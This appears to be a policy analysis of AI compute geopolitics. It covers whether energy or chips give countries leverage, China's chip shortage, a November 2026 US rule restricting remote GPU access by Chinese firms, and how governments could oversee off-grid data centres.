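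*AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) recommends that the European Union speed up permits, expand grids and secure more power, and it opposes excluding providers because they are foreign. By this argument, energy policy does bring influence, mainly by attracting companies that could go elsewhere.

Taxes can matter more to a data center's owner than the price of power. If a gigawatt of servers costs $44 billion, a yearly tax of 1% on their initial value would cost $440 million. For a site using a constant 1 GW, that is equivalent to an extra $50 per megawatt-hour, almost as much as the estimated price of steady solar power from Al Dhafra. A host that offered cheap electricity could therefore take back most of the benefit through taxes, so companies would want a firm promise that it wouldn't.

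Seizing a data center would bring a government working computers, but their importance would fade quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates. If the world's total grew at that rate, a country that seized a share *s*₀ and could buy no more chips would have, after *t* years,

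$$s(t) = s_0 \times 2.5^{-t}$$

A 2% share would fall to 0.8% after one year and 0.3% after two. Seizure might still be worthwhile for a government that needed the computers for one urgent purpose, but it would be a poor way to stay near the frontier. Cutting the site off would immediately harm its users, but the host would lose its income from the site and probably future investors.

### China has the power but not the chips

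If energy determined control, China should be in a strong position, because it can build quickly and cheaply. *China built an AI campus's first phase* (Linford, 2026) describes a SemiAnalysis visit to the wind-powered Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia, where the Chinese company Envision finished the first 120 MW within a year at about a fifth of the American cost.

China can also use electricity to make up for inefficient chips. Huawei's site at Horinger needs roughly two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same computing, which a country with plenty of power can supply. But extra electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could drop to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

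Chinese data centers are moving to domestic chips, partly because their government wants them to. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60% and that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI GPUs, although it puts their data center chips five to ten years behind those of Nvidia and AMD. Epoch AI finds that, measured by rated computing power, Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI chips over the year to April 2026. American limits on what Nvidia could sell contributed to both trends.

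US limits on chip sales to China have changed often. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a better chip than it could sell there before. Chinese companies then waited several months for permission to order it, and only certain institutions and uses qualified. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes mixed signals from Washington in January 2026, when new licensing made H200 sales possible again while members of Congress grew more interested in restricting Chinese access to chips through the cloud.

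That access had been an important way around the controls. The Carnegie Endowment cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was remotely using about 2,300 advanced chips. Chinese companies' willingness to rent computers abroad is good evidence that they lack chips more than electricity.

The shortage has not kept China out of the competition. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser on its own for about $1,000 each. Better methods can partly replace computing power. The commercial gap is wider. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

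### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses American exports, has now restricted remote access as well. The rule is meant to keep companies from avoiding the existing controls by using data centers in third countries, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.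 An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760\ \text{H100s}$$

At the ratio Newkirk and colleagues use, these chips need only about 1 MW of power, so the rule covers almost any site where a Chinese company could train a large model. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be three times the threshold if each was at least as powerful as an H100.

An operator can't avoid the rule by dividing chips among several buildings, because the rule adds up the chips in data centers that share work over a network. The rule also applies when the owner of chips already abroad starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centers that were doing so before November 19, 2026 have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, or they may "face future export restrictions." An owner content with its existing chips would have less to lose from this threat than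 one that wants to grow.

Whether a company needs a license can depend on its owner's nationality, but not on its source of electricity. The rule adds license requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters or parents. A Brazilian company with its own solar farm would need a license for its chips, while a qualifying American company operating in Brazil would not. Countries that want licenses may have to accept political conditions, as the UAE did.

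Early reports suggest that the rule could slow Chinese AI development. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects the gap to reach a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Z.AI had hoped to finish training its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and release it by the end of 2026, but one person said the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

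These predictions come from unnamed sources and were made a week after the rule took effect. Chips are also only part of the explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic had already delayed GLM-5.5 by getting better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Z.AI has also found ways to use less computing. It says GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), matches models three to four times as large.

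American controls now cover AI models as well as chips. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum. A country with its own power, data centers and enough licensed chips could still lose access to the models its companies wanted to run.

### Which is scarcer, chips or power?

Energy would matter more if chip factories expanded faster than the power supply. Chips are becoming more efficient, so electricity demand grows more slowly than computing. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its electricity demand grew 9.5-fold, from 0.2 to 1.9 GW. Its computing per watt therefore rose by about a third each year. If the same is true of the whole industry, the power needed for each year's new chips grows by a factor of

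$$\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{17/9.5}} \approx 1.9$$

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that total grows 2.5-fold in 2026, the extra 30 million would need about 25 GW at Colossus 2's efficiency, excluding cooling, and the chips sold in 2027 would need about 47 GW. Even in Thomas's highest forecast, American data centers will have 13 GW of on-site power by the end of 2027. Grids would have to supply most of the rest, or chip sales would have to slow.

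High chip rents in 2026 don't show whether chips or power are scarcer, because customers rent chips that already have power, and a shortage of either would raise rents. Rents can also fall for other reasons. The rent for Nvidia's B300 dropped 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour, while Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

Large numbers of idle chips would be better evidence of a power shortage. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, but it got that figure by assuming a three-month lag between sale and operation. Some lag is normal because companies have to assemble, ship and install the servers. Even in a shortage, few chips might sit idle, because developers usually take delivery only when a building has power.

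American developers' choices are more informative. They pay extra for gas turbines that arrive sooner because power often determines when a site can open. The total supply of chips has not yet limited the largest AI developers as directly. The five developers in the table used less than a third of all the computing sold by the end of 2025, and OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the industry's quarterly sales grew more slowly. Once a few developers use most of the world's chips, they will be able to grow only as fast as chip production does.

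In 2026, power was probably the more common cause of delay in the United States, while chips were clearly scarcer in China. But a power shortage would not give energy suppliers the kind of control that chip suppliers have. A developer that can't get a grid connection can try another state, buy gas engines or build a solar farm. One that can't get advanced American chips has few alternatives, as the Chinese companies have found. Cheap solar power weakens energy suppliers' leverage by adding another way to get electricity, but it leaves chip suppliers' leverage intact. Batteries are the main exception, because China makes most of them.

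### Would off-grid solar be harder to oversee?

The evidence on this question is indirect. A grid connection gives a government two means of oversight that it would not have over an off-grid site. The application to connect reveals how much power a developer wants, often years in advance, and the grid operator can later cut the supply. An off-grid site also falls outside rules for grid users, such as the reporting requirements in Texas.

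However, a large solar site would be very hard to hide because anyone with satellite images could see the panels. The site would still need permits from the host state, which could send inspectors or close it.

Small sites are easier to conceal, but solar power would add little secrecy. The 760 H100s at the American threshold would need about 6 MW of panels on 25 acres, which might look from above like part of an ordinary solar farm. But a site that draws 1 MW could also pass for an ordinary business on the grid.

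Governments can also watch the chips and the companies that run them. Richardson and colleagues cite a proposal that data center operators record how AI companies use the operators' computers, check those companies' claims and enforce regulations. Operators could do all this at an off-grid site. Smuggling is a more serious obstacle, because it removes chips from the sales records that governments would use to find them. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers sent more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024, enough to fill over a hundred sites at the threshold.
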